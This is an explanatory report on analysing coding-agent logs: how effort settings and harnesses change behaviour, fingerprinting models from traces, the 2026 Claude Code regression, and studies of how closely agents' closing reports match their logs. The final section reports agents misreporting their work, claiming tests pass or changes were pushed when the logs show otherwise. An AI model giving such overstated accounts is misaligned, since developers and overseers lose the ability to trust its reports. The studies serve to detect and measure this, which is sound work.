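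Changing the effort level can change behaviour just as much, even with the same model. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels, twice on each of the 110 tasks. The table gives averages per run for three of the levels.

| Measure | Low | Medium | xHigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploration and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
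| File changes | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Test invocations | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that inspected changes after the last write | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

More than half of the additional actions at xHigh were exploration and reading. The agent also became far more likely to review its changes before finishing. The small rise in test invocations could be due to chance. The unproductive tail did not clearly change, so the extra work was not mostly aimless activity at the end of a run.

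Reading made up 23% to 25% of all actions at every effort level, while the share of file changes fell from 19.9% at Low to 15.4% at xHigh. Dividing the shares gives roughly 1.2 reads per edit at Low and 1.6 at xHigh. A drop in reads per edit could therefore come from a lower effort setting alone, with no change in the model or harness.

### Changes in the harness

The harness strongly influences which tools a model uses. Badertdinov and Golubev compared two models, each in the generic harness and in its own vendor's product. The table gives percentages of recognised edits, except in the last row, which gives percentages of recognised reads. A "dedicated tool" is one that the harness provides for editing or reading. "Shell redirection" means a command that sends text straight into a file.

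| Method | Opus 4.7, generic | Opus 4.7, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, generic | GPT-5.5, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits: dedicated tool | 37.0% | 92.4% | 0.5% | 30.9% |
| Edits: shell redirection | 24.4% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 7.1% |
| Edits: Python script | 4.6% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Reads: dedicated tool | 5.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.7 switched almost entirely to the tools that Claude Code provides. GPT-5.5 changed less and still made over half of its edits in Codex through Python scripts.

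These figures show how the models edited, but not whether they did more or less work. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own harness and changed one component at a time, because complete harnesses differ in many ways at once. In one experiment, they removed the dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing and left the model with a command line. Nemotron-3 550B, an open-weight model, then made 32% fewer calls on a benchmark of GitHub issues and solved slightly more of the issues. It probably made fewer calls because it combined several operations in one command.

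By contrast, 32.8% of Mistral Medium 3.5's runs on the same benchmark ended without a single edit when it had only the command line, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. Removing the tools also removed some automatic checks on edits, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole interface and not just the number of tools.

Fan and colleagues also switched off a feature that has the model keep a written plan. With the feature on, Nemotron-3 550B made about a quarter fewer tool calls on the GitHub issues, mostly because it checked less after its edits. Someone who saw only the logs might have concluded that the vendor had switched to a less thorough model.

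The design of a tool can also affect when an agent uses it. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) measures when calls occur by dividing each call's position in a run by the run's length. Calls to the search tool NLSearch clustered near the start, while calls to Python occurred throughout.

The harness can almost entirely determine how many steps an agent takes. Oderinwale studied public traces from ten agents, most built on models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 averaged 32.7 steps per task in SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model choose its next action. In Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure, the same model took 13.0 steps whether or not it solved the task.

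Oderinwale also compared how often each agent used each unit of behaviour, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two agents with frequencies *p* and *q*, this is the entropy (a measure of variety) of their average, minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*) / 2) − ½H(*p*) − ½H(*q*)

The divergence is 0 if the two agents use every unit equally often and 1 if they have no units in common. It was 0.533 for the same model in two harnesses and 0.518 for different generations of one model family. Changing the harness thus altered behaviour about as much as changing the model's generation, though only a few agents were available for the comparison.

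Li and colleagues applied CodeTracer to traces from Claude Code, a commercial harness, and found more than 40 specialised tools, compared with 5 to 10 in typical research harnesses. Claude Code can also run several calls at the same time, which makes their order ambiguous. If a model requests an edit and a test run in the same response, the test may have run on either the old or the new code, so measures that depend on order, such as the unproductive tail, may be wrong.

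Li and colleagues also found that Claude Code explored less per change than the research agents did. They warn against comparing the numbers directly, because the Claude Code traces came from a different mix of tasks.

### Recognising an agent from its behaviour

If stacks have stable habits, we should be able to identify one from its actions alone. Badertdinov and Golubev tested this with 111 stacks and 413 Python projects. They split the projects into two groups and computed a profile of each stack in each group. Each profile has eight numbers, four of which measure how much the stack explored, read, wrote and tested. The other four measure how varied its actions were, how often it switched between types of action, how often it inspected its changes after the last write, and how often it stopped without a passing test after that write. The profiles left out tool names, total actions and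 whether the agent solved the task.

They then took a profile from one group and found the most similar profile in the other. The two profiles belonged to the same stack in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% by chance.

The authors acknowledge that this result is confounded because the stacks did not all run the same mix of tasks. If one stack mostly had tasks that required long searches, its profile would show a lot of searching in both groups of projects, and the match could reflect the tasks instead of the stack.

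The type of task can greatly affect a profile. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 15.9% of its actions changing files on SWE-rebench, where it repairs existing code. In *ProgramBench*, where it writes a program from scratch, it spent 48.7% of its turns writing. The two studies use different harnesses and categories, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A smaller test by Badertdinov and Golubev controls better for differences between tasks. They ran 16 stacks on the same 111 tasks in five programming languages and compared each stack with the average for each task. Profiles built from two or three of the languages identified the right stack in the remaining languages in 90.3% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. Accuracy was 56.3% for the hardest split of the languages.

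Both tests mostly distinguish between models within one harness. In the larger test, 107 of the 111 stacks used the generic harness. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an observer could recognise the same model in a different harness.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method for checking whether a service that advertises one model is secretly running another. LIDAR has the agent carry out three short coding tasks, each in two versions that differ in one condition. In one task, for example, the first test run either proceeds normally or fails with a temporary error. The software converts the six traces into 272 numbers and compares them with earlier traces from known models.

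When every trace came from one of 24 models for which LIDAR had reference traces, it identified the right model in 91.39% to 98.89% of cases, depending on the harness. When the test also included models without reference traces, its balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown models equally, fell to about 80%.

Wang and colleagues collected separate reference traces for each harness and kept the harness fixed during the test. Users of Claude Code or Codex have less control, because the vendor can update both the harness and the model. If the agent's behaviour changes after an update, either could be the cause.

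Training can also make different models behave alike. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from Claude 3.7's traces, and Oderinwale measured a divergence of 0.250 between the two, the smallest of any pair. Overall, ProcGrep attributed traces to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, but traces from a model trained to imitate another are harder to attribute. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a provider tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, and they treat LIDAR's results as evidence of a model's identity rather than proof.

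### Why actions don't give reasons

A rise in any of these measures can be a good or a bad sign. In the Claude Code traces that Li and colleagues examined, less exploration per change was associated with more solved tasks, but Oderinwale found that successful runs contained relatively more browsing. The studies used different tasks and harnesses, so both findings may be correct. A developer therefore can't conclude that an agent has become worse just because it makes fewer reads per edit.

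Researchers can instead judge whether each step helped. Li and colleagues classified 22% of the steps in solved runs as ineffective, compared with 40% in unsolved runs. Such judgements are difficult, although people who independently labelled the same failed runs agreed fairly well on the step where the trouble began (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). CodeTracer's best score for finding the steps that contributed to a failure was only 48%, on a scale that combines the share of those steps it found with the share of its answers that were right.

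Even an accurate label for every step would not explain why the agent took it. The agent in the login session may have opened `fake_clock.py` because it suspected the clock, or because it habitually opens every file a test uses.

Badertdinov and Golubev did not examine reasoning text, and they warn readers not to treat behavioural profiles as evidence about a model's reasoning. Still, they describe Opus 5's testing in one case study as "cautious". Opus 5 ran a targeted test, then the full test suite, and then checked which files had changed. Caution, a trained routine or an instruction in the prompt could have led to those steps, and the traces don't show which did.

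Experiments can narrow down the possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. LIDAR's paired tasks differ in only one condition, so a consistent difference in behaviour between the versions is probably a response to that condition. But if an agent immediately repeats a test that failed with a temporary error, it may have recognised the error as temporary, or it may repeat any command that fails. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by adding a task in which the error is permanent.

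## The 2026 Claude Code regression as seen in its users' logs

In early 2026 many developers thought that Claude Code's work was getting worse, but few could measure it. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, reported the problem in GitHub issue 42796, backed by an analysis of two months of session logs. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue's title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Three weeks later Anthropic traced users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code. These did not include the hiding of the model's reasoning text, the change that the analysis had put first.

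### Claude's analysis of its own sessions

The logs belonged to the developer Ben Vanik, who published the full analysis online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026). It covered 6,852 log files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks, dated from 30 January to 1 April. Three of the four projects were parts of IREE, a compiler for machine-learning models, and the fourth was Bureau, a system for running many agents together.

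Claude Opus 4.6 produced the analysis from these logs and added a closing first-person note asking Anthropic to give back its "ability to think". *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's reconstruction of the case, recounts the objection that there is little reason to trust a report written by the model it describes as impaired. This objection is weaker for the counts than for the explanation, because a simple script can count reads and edits, and anyone with the logs could repeat the count. But Claude also wrote the causal explanation, and some of its totals don't agree with each other.

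The clearest example involves a script that Vanik used to keep the agent from quitting early. If the agent's closing message contained a phrase such as "should I continue" or "known limitation", the script kept it from stopping and told it to continue. Vanik reports that the script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. However, the counts by phrase type add up to 149, and the counts by date add up to 176 even though they cover only the IREE projects. The earlier count of zero also means little, because Vanik wrote the script in response to the trouble and added each phrase after the agent had used it.

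### What the tool calls showed

The tool calls give better evidence. The table shows the main results for three periods.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits without a prior read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file writes, as a share of changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
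| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis counts an edit as having no prior read if the agent had not read the file in its "recent tool history", but it doesn't specify how far back that goes. In the login session, for example, the agent read `session.py` in call 3 and edited it in call 9. If "recent" meant the last five calls, this edit would count as having no prior read.

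Still, Vanik describes the kind of damage that blind edits would cause. The agent inserted new code between a comment and the function it described, which is an easy mistake to make when editing a file without reading it. He also had to interrupt the agent more often, reaching 11.4 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls in the last days of March. He decided when to interrupt, so the interruptions reflect his own judgement and don't depend on Claude's reading of the logs.

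The model might also have begun to search files that it used to open. One user complained about this behaviour in newer Claude models in *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, a later discussion among programmers. But it probably doesn't account for Vanik's figures, because a broader ratio of research to changes, which appears to include searches, fell almost as steeply, from 8.7 to 2.8.

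### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Readable reasoning text disappeared from Vanik's logs between 5 and 12 March. The share of reasoning blocks with hidden text was 1.5% on the first day, 58.4% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March, which looks like a gradual rollout. Each block still had its encrypted signature. Longer text generally gives a longer signature, so the signature's length can be used to estimate how much the model had written.

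Vanik's logs contained 7,146 blocks with both a signature and readable text. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The analysis doesn't print its conversion formula, but the published examples all fit this one:

estimated characters of reasoning ≈ 0.378 × characters of signature

A signature of 1,560 characters therefore implies about 589 characters of reasoning, or roughly 100 words. The 600-character signature that McCanna found in his own log would imply about 227 characters.

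By this method, the median block had about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March, and 600 after 12 March. The estimated length had fallen 67% by late February, before Claude Code hid any text.

The readable text was only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the 7,146 pairs relate the length of the full reasoning to the length of its summary, and "589 characters" estimates how long the summary would have been. The signature's length is the better guide to how much the model reasoned.

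The relation also may not hold after a change of model or format. Suppose Anthropic began compressing the text before encrypting it, and every signature came out half as long. The correlation within each period could stay at 0.971, but every estimate for the new blocks would be half what it should be. Formats do change. Claude 4 models, for example, no longer produce the redacted reasoning blocks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*.

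The 67% fall may be partly due to a change of model. The baseline of 2,200 characters ends on 8 February, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny says Claude Opus 4.6, which allocates reasoning in a new way, arrived on 9 February. The analysis doesn't state which model produced the baseline blocks.

The logs held readable text until early March, so Vanik could have checked some of this by calculating the correlation separately for each week and each model in that period. The analysis gives only one correlation for all 7,146 pairs. For later weeks, he would have needed to turn the summaries back on to collect new pairs, but at least one user reported that the setting for this had no effect.

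The logs provide no good evidence that reasoning varied more by hour after it was hidden. The analysis suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest after the reasoning was hidden, compared with 2.6 times before. But the highest value, at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another that has 50 blocks, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

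### Cherny's reply

Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, responded on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the text was "a UI-only change" that made responses faster and did not affect the reasoning. He suggested that Claude might have wrongly inferred from the missing text in the logs that no reasoning took place. This only partly answers the analysis, which had used the signatures to estimate the hidden text instead of treating it as absent.

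Cherny did confirm two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 to medium. Cherny considered medium the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users, and he told those who disagreed to raise the effort setting.

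Users disputed several parts of the reply. Cherny pointed out that a dialog had announced the lower default, but one developer learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived", which cost him about a day of work. Another participant said that Vanik already had every suggested setting at its maximum. If that was true of every session, the lower default can't have affected them. The published analysis doesn't list the settings for each session, so readers can't use it to check this.

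Cherny closed the GitHub issue as completed. Later the same day, according to *Thinking Depth Regression*, he examined five transcripts from another user. In them, the model had made up a version number for the payment service Stripe's API, part of a commit identifier and a list of software packages. Anthropic's telemetry showed that all of this user's requests had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused these errors. Cherny reported that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns with errors, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He thought that adaptive reasoning was allocating too little reasoning to some turns.

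This is the most direct evidence in the case linking missing reasoning to bad output, but it is limited. The five sessions came from one person, who sent them in because they went wrong. Cherny didn't say how many correct turns also had no reasoning, and without that number we can't tell how much a missing reasoning block raises the risk of an invented fact.

He recommended a setting that switched adaptive reasoning off. The user who had supplied the transcripts tried it and soon posted new failures, but someone else found it made a huge difference. Developers can't repeat this experiment on some newer models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 return an error if a request sets a fixed reasoning budget.

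### Anthropic's account of 23 April

By mid-April the complaints had reached the general press. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) described users trading benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. A week later, on 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three causes.

The earliest change was the lower default effort, which this account dates to 4 March, a day later than Cherny had. In the company's internal tests, medium effort had "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter delays. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and later called the decision to lower it the wrong tradeoff.

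The next cause was a bug that Anthropic shipped on 26 March. The company had meant to delete older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour without activity, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the harness sent the server an instruction with every later request to keep only the most recent reasoning block.

If the developer in the login session had gone to lunch after call 8 and then asked the agent to continue, the agent would still have had the contents of `fake_clock.py` in its conversation, but it would soon have lost its notes on why it had ruled out the clock. It might then have reopened the file or made an edit that contradicted its earlier plan. Anthropic connected the bug to reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. It also believes the bug made users reach their usage limits sooner, because deleting reasoning prevented the server from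 reusing work it had already done on the prompt. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last cause was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. To make the model less wordy, the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic later tested the prompt with individual lines removed and found that the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

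Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers. Some had already cancelled, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the explanation had come roughly seven weeks after the first change.

### The two timelines together

The following table sets Anthropic's changes against Vanik's logs. The weekly figures for reads per edit refer to weeks that start on a Monday.

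| Date in 2026 | Change by Anthropic | What Vanik's logs show | What the change could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 with adaptive reasoning by default | Reads per edit: 5.2 that week, 2.8 the next. Estimated reasoning down 67% by late February | Possibly both declines |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort lowered to medium | Reads per edit: 2.5 that week, then 2.2 and 1.7 | Part of the further decline, if the sessions used the default |
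| 5–12 March | Reasoning text hidden | Readable reasoning falls from 100% to 0% of blocks | The missing text only |
| 26 March | Bug that repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning | Reads per edit: 2.0 that week, 1.6 the next. Self-corrections and interruptions rise | At most part of the last week's results |
| 16 April | Instruction to be brief | Nothing, since the logs end on 1 April | None of the logged changes |

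Cherny's reply is the only source for the adaptive-reasoning row. In its 23 April account, Anthropic didn't mention adaptive reasoning, either as a cause or as something it had ruled out.

### How well the audit holds up

Vanik's logs did record a real change in behaviour. Reads per edit fell in most weeks from early February to mid-March, self-corrections and interruptions rose, and many other users complained independently. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that those problems were in the harness, not the models.

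The analysis's explanation is weaker, because its own data count against the summary's claim that the hiding of reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. About four-fifths of the fall in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.8, shows up in the average for the period before 8 March. The estimated length of reasoning was also slightly greater after the hiding was complete than in the first days of March. The hiding did remove the text that users would have needed to notice a decline.

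The three causes Anthropic named don't explain the February decline either, because all of them came later. The lower default effort might account for some of the later decline. In Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison of effort levels, reads per edit were about a quarter lower at Low than at xHigh. Vanik's ratio fell by 29% between the second and third periods, from 2.8 to 2.0. The two differences are similar in size, but the studies used different models and tasks, and the change in Claude Code's default was smaller than the gap between xHigh and Low.

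The early baseline is small. Its 72 edits without a prior read made up 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,400 edits for the next 23 days and 14,900 for the 16 days after that. The highest weekly ratio, 21.8 reads per edit, comes from only three days at the end of January. The decline doesn't depend on those days, since the ratio also fell from 6.3 and 5.2 in the first two weeks of February to 2.8 in the third.

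A more serious problem, reflected in the growing number of edits, is that Vanik was using Claude Code differently. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. By early March he was running five to ten or more across ten projects, and 26% of March's requests came from subagents. New projects require more new files, which would raise the share of whole-file writes. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the count might record an edit without a prior read. A person watching ten sessions also can't guide each one as closely as before. The published figures combine all four projects, so readers can't use them to separate these effects from a change in the product.

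The workload also weakens the most dramatic numbers as evidence. According to Vanik, his requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while he typed almost the same number of prompts. At cloud prices, the cost would have risen from $345 to $42,121. He attributed a five- to tenfold increase to his expansion and a further ten- to fifteenfold increase to wasted work, but he didn't explain how he separated the two.

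The February request count is probably too low, in which case the true increase was smaller. The analysis implies about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone, more than ten for every request recorded in January and February combined.

Logs can date a change much more precisely when they record the quantity that changed. *Thinking Depth Regression* summarises another investigation from the same spring, in which Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to find out how long Anthropic's servers kept processed prompts for reuse. For 33 days in a row, every entry lasted an hour. On 6 March, entries that lasted five minutes reappeared, and within days they made up most of the total. Swanson could read the lifetime directly from his logs, whereas Vanik had to infer the amount of reasoning from file reads and the length of encrypted text.

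### What only Anthropic could establish

All three changes Anthropic described altered the requests that Claude Code sent from the developer's machine. The effort level was a parameter, the instruction to delete reasoning was a header, and the word limit was part of the system prompt. A developer who had captured the API traffic throughout could have seen each change appear, but not whether the repeated deletion was intentional or how much any of the changes reduced quality.

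The server side is harder to check. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison reported at the time. Users saw less intelligent answers, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. These symptoms resemble those of 2026 and look much the same in a session log, although the cause was in a different layer.

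In 2026 Anthropic said that its API and the servers that run the models were unaffected, which outsiders cannot verify. One user in the discussion of Cherny's reply reported seeing the same visible self-corrections on Anthropic's chat website, which the company did not list as affected. The three named changes don't explain that report, though ordinary variation could.

Only Anthropic could also compare many users' full reasoning text before and after each change. It has not published such a comparison, which would show whether adaptive reasoning had shortened the reasoning on difficult turns, the main question that remains unanswered in Vanik's logs.

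Cherny's claim that the hiding affected only the display also rests largely on Anthropic's word, although the signature lengths are consistent with it. But Anthropic says that a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Display code had therefore affected which reasoning the model kept, and sessions like Vanik's may have escaped the bug. Anthropic doesn't identify the change, so it may not have been the hiding that Vanik observed.

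### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests detected the drop in quality from lower effort, and the company accepted it in exchange for speed. The tests did not detect the other two faults.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. InfoQ (2026) emphasised that many employees were not using the public version of Claude Code. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce, and the display change hid it even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

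Afterwards the company gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The brevity instruction passed several weeks of testing because no evaluation in the original set showed a decline. A broader set later revealed the 3% drop. Effects of this size are easy to miss. An outside tracker described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs 50 tasks a day, and a one-day change is statistically significant only if it is about 13.8% or larger.

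Each change reached a different group of users on a different date, so their reports looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The company has since promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality.

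## How closely an agent's report matches its log

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent's closing message is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. (They are a different team from the one behind *ProgramBench*.) A second agent that picks up the task later may rely on the same message, and so may the software that scores agents in training. That software could then reward confident wording regardless of the quality of the work.

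A report can leave something out, or contain a claim that is false or that the log doesn't support. In the login session, the agent's report didn't mention that it had run only one test file. If the agent had written "all tests pass", the log wouldn't have supported the claim, though it might still have been true. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice because the report contains no claim to check against the log.

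### SWE-chat

Much of the evidence comes from one collection of real sessions, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions come from public GitHub repositories whose developers chose to install a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves each session's transcript in the repository and links it to the resulting commits, so researchers can see which of the agent's lines the developer kept. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

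People who publish their sessions are early adopters, and the collection contains no private company code. It may also miss failures, because a developer who gives up on a session may never commit its log. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that the average would be 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero.

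### How much of the log reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a smaller release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a language model split it into claims. About 63% of the claims described an action, 32% an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% something the agent had not done.

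They then matched each claim to at most one tool call. If a claim named a file or command, the software picked the first call in the log whose target contained that name. A language model handled the claims that this rule couldn't place, which were about half. Omission is the share of tool calls left without a claim:

omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by a claim ÷ all tool calls)

The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so the typical report referred to about one action in eleven.

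The method limits how complete a report can appear, because each claim can match at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which can match at most 7% of the log. The report on the login session has two claims, so its omission is at least 83%, though many developers would be content with the report. The matching can also pick the wrong call. The claim "I updated `session.py`" would match call 3, which read the file, instead of call 9, which edited it, although this would not change the omission figure.

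A second measure is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which penalises both missing and invented actions. Suppose the model read the login report and listed one edit and one command. Both are among the log's 12 actions, so the score would be 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 12), or 0.29. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.202.

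This reader was instructed not to assume actions missing from the report, even if a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. A developer who knows that agents read files before editing them would guess more of the log correctly, but would not learn from the report which files the agent had read.

Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Incomplete reports are therefore normal and are little evidence that a session went badly.

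### Drift toward the plan

Agents often write a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know which the report resembles more when the agent departs from its plan: the plan or the log. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. They compared these using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed:

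divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but runs the tests before the edit. The plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and the log is READ, EXECUTE, WRITE. At most two of the three types can be matched in the same order, so divergence is 1/3. The agent then reports, "I changed the code and ran the tests", which is WRITE, EXECUTE. The whole report fits the plan but only half of it fits the log, so repair is 0.5. A developer who read this report would assume the tests covered the change.

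Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). Reports were closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the plan when the agent had departed from it most.

Some of this correlation could come from classification errors. If an agent edits a file with a shell script and the software records EXECUTE, an edit that appears in both the plan and the report seems to be missing from the log. This raises both divergence and repair. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but it wouldn't remove this kind of error. The data also don't show why agents would report this way. Agents may summarise from the plan, or training may have favoured tidy accounts.

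A person checked the plans the language model had extracted from 50 passages. The F1 score was 0.814, above the 0.75 the researchers had required in advance.

### Unsupported claims

The other check, in which a language model judged whether the log supported each claim, proved unreliable. A person judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on 56% of them (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance-level agreement). The model judged 67% of these claims to be supported, while the person judged 36% to be. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The person's figure isn't a general rate either, because the sample was chosen to cover all of the model's verdict categories.

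Individual cases still show how an agent's report can differ from its log. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push.

Yang and colleagues looked for cases in which the agent itself admitted that its report was inaccurate. They started from 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting labelled in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions. Tang and colleagues identified misalignment by looking for developers' objections. Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of misalignment cases over time, but the overall rate of misalignment fell, so false reports may not have become more common.

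From these examples, Yang and colleagues kept 395 claims about the work that a user challenged and the agent then admitted was wrong or corrected. They checked each claim against the session's records, because an agent may apologise for a claim that was right. They couldn't judge 56 of the claims from the records. They sorted the other 339 into four categories, and a claim could belong to more than one.

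| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to a branch that the pull request didn't track |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent stated that a tool prints no final message in a dry run, although the user had a dry run that printed one |
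| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as healthy in production, but the health check had covered an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it pushed to the wrong place. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer.

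These cases can't show how often agents make unfaithful claims, because they were all selected for containing a problem. Selecting on admissions probably also distorts each category's share. Users notice when a feature still fails, but they may never discover that a health check covered the wrong version. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims.

To estimate how often reports are unfaithful, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports about work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. The 37.24% figure includes reports with trivial errors, such as a wrong file count, as well as those with false claims about deployment. It could be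 too low, because a report counted as having no unfaithful claims if its only doubtful ones were impossible to settle. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not as a rate for all of SWE-chat.

They also built FaithDetector, which prompts GPT-6 Astra with the four categories and has it compare a report with the session up to that point. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

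| On unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of them found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Roughly one in five of the 2,356 test claims was unfaithful, an estimate calculated from these scores.

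An automated check worked well in this study and badly in the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The two studies used different instructions and different samples, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. FaithDetector's developers also acknowledge that the reference labels may share some of its errors. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that installing packages had created a lock file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates one.

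### Checking a report line by line

To see what such a check involves, suppose the calls in the login session came in a slightly different order. The agent edits `session.py` in call 9 and runs `test_login.py` in call 10, and every test in that file passes. It then edits `client.py` in call 11 and looks at the changes with `git diff` in call 12. Its closing message has four lines.

| Line in the report | What the log shows | Verdict |
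|---|---|---|
| "I updated `session.py` and `client.py`." | Successful edits in calls 9 and 11; call 12 lists both files | Supported |
| "I left the one-hour limit unchanged." | Call 7 reads `auth_config.toml`, and no call edits it | Supported |
| "Tests pass." | Call 10 ran one test file, before the edit to `client.py` | Unsupported |
| "Sessions no longer fail after an hour." | The only test of this is call 10 | Unsupported for the final code |

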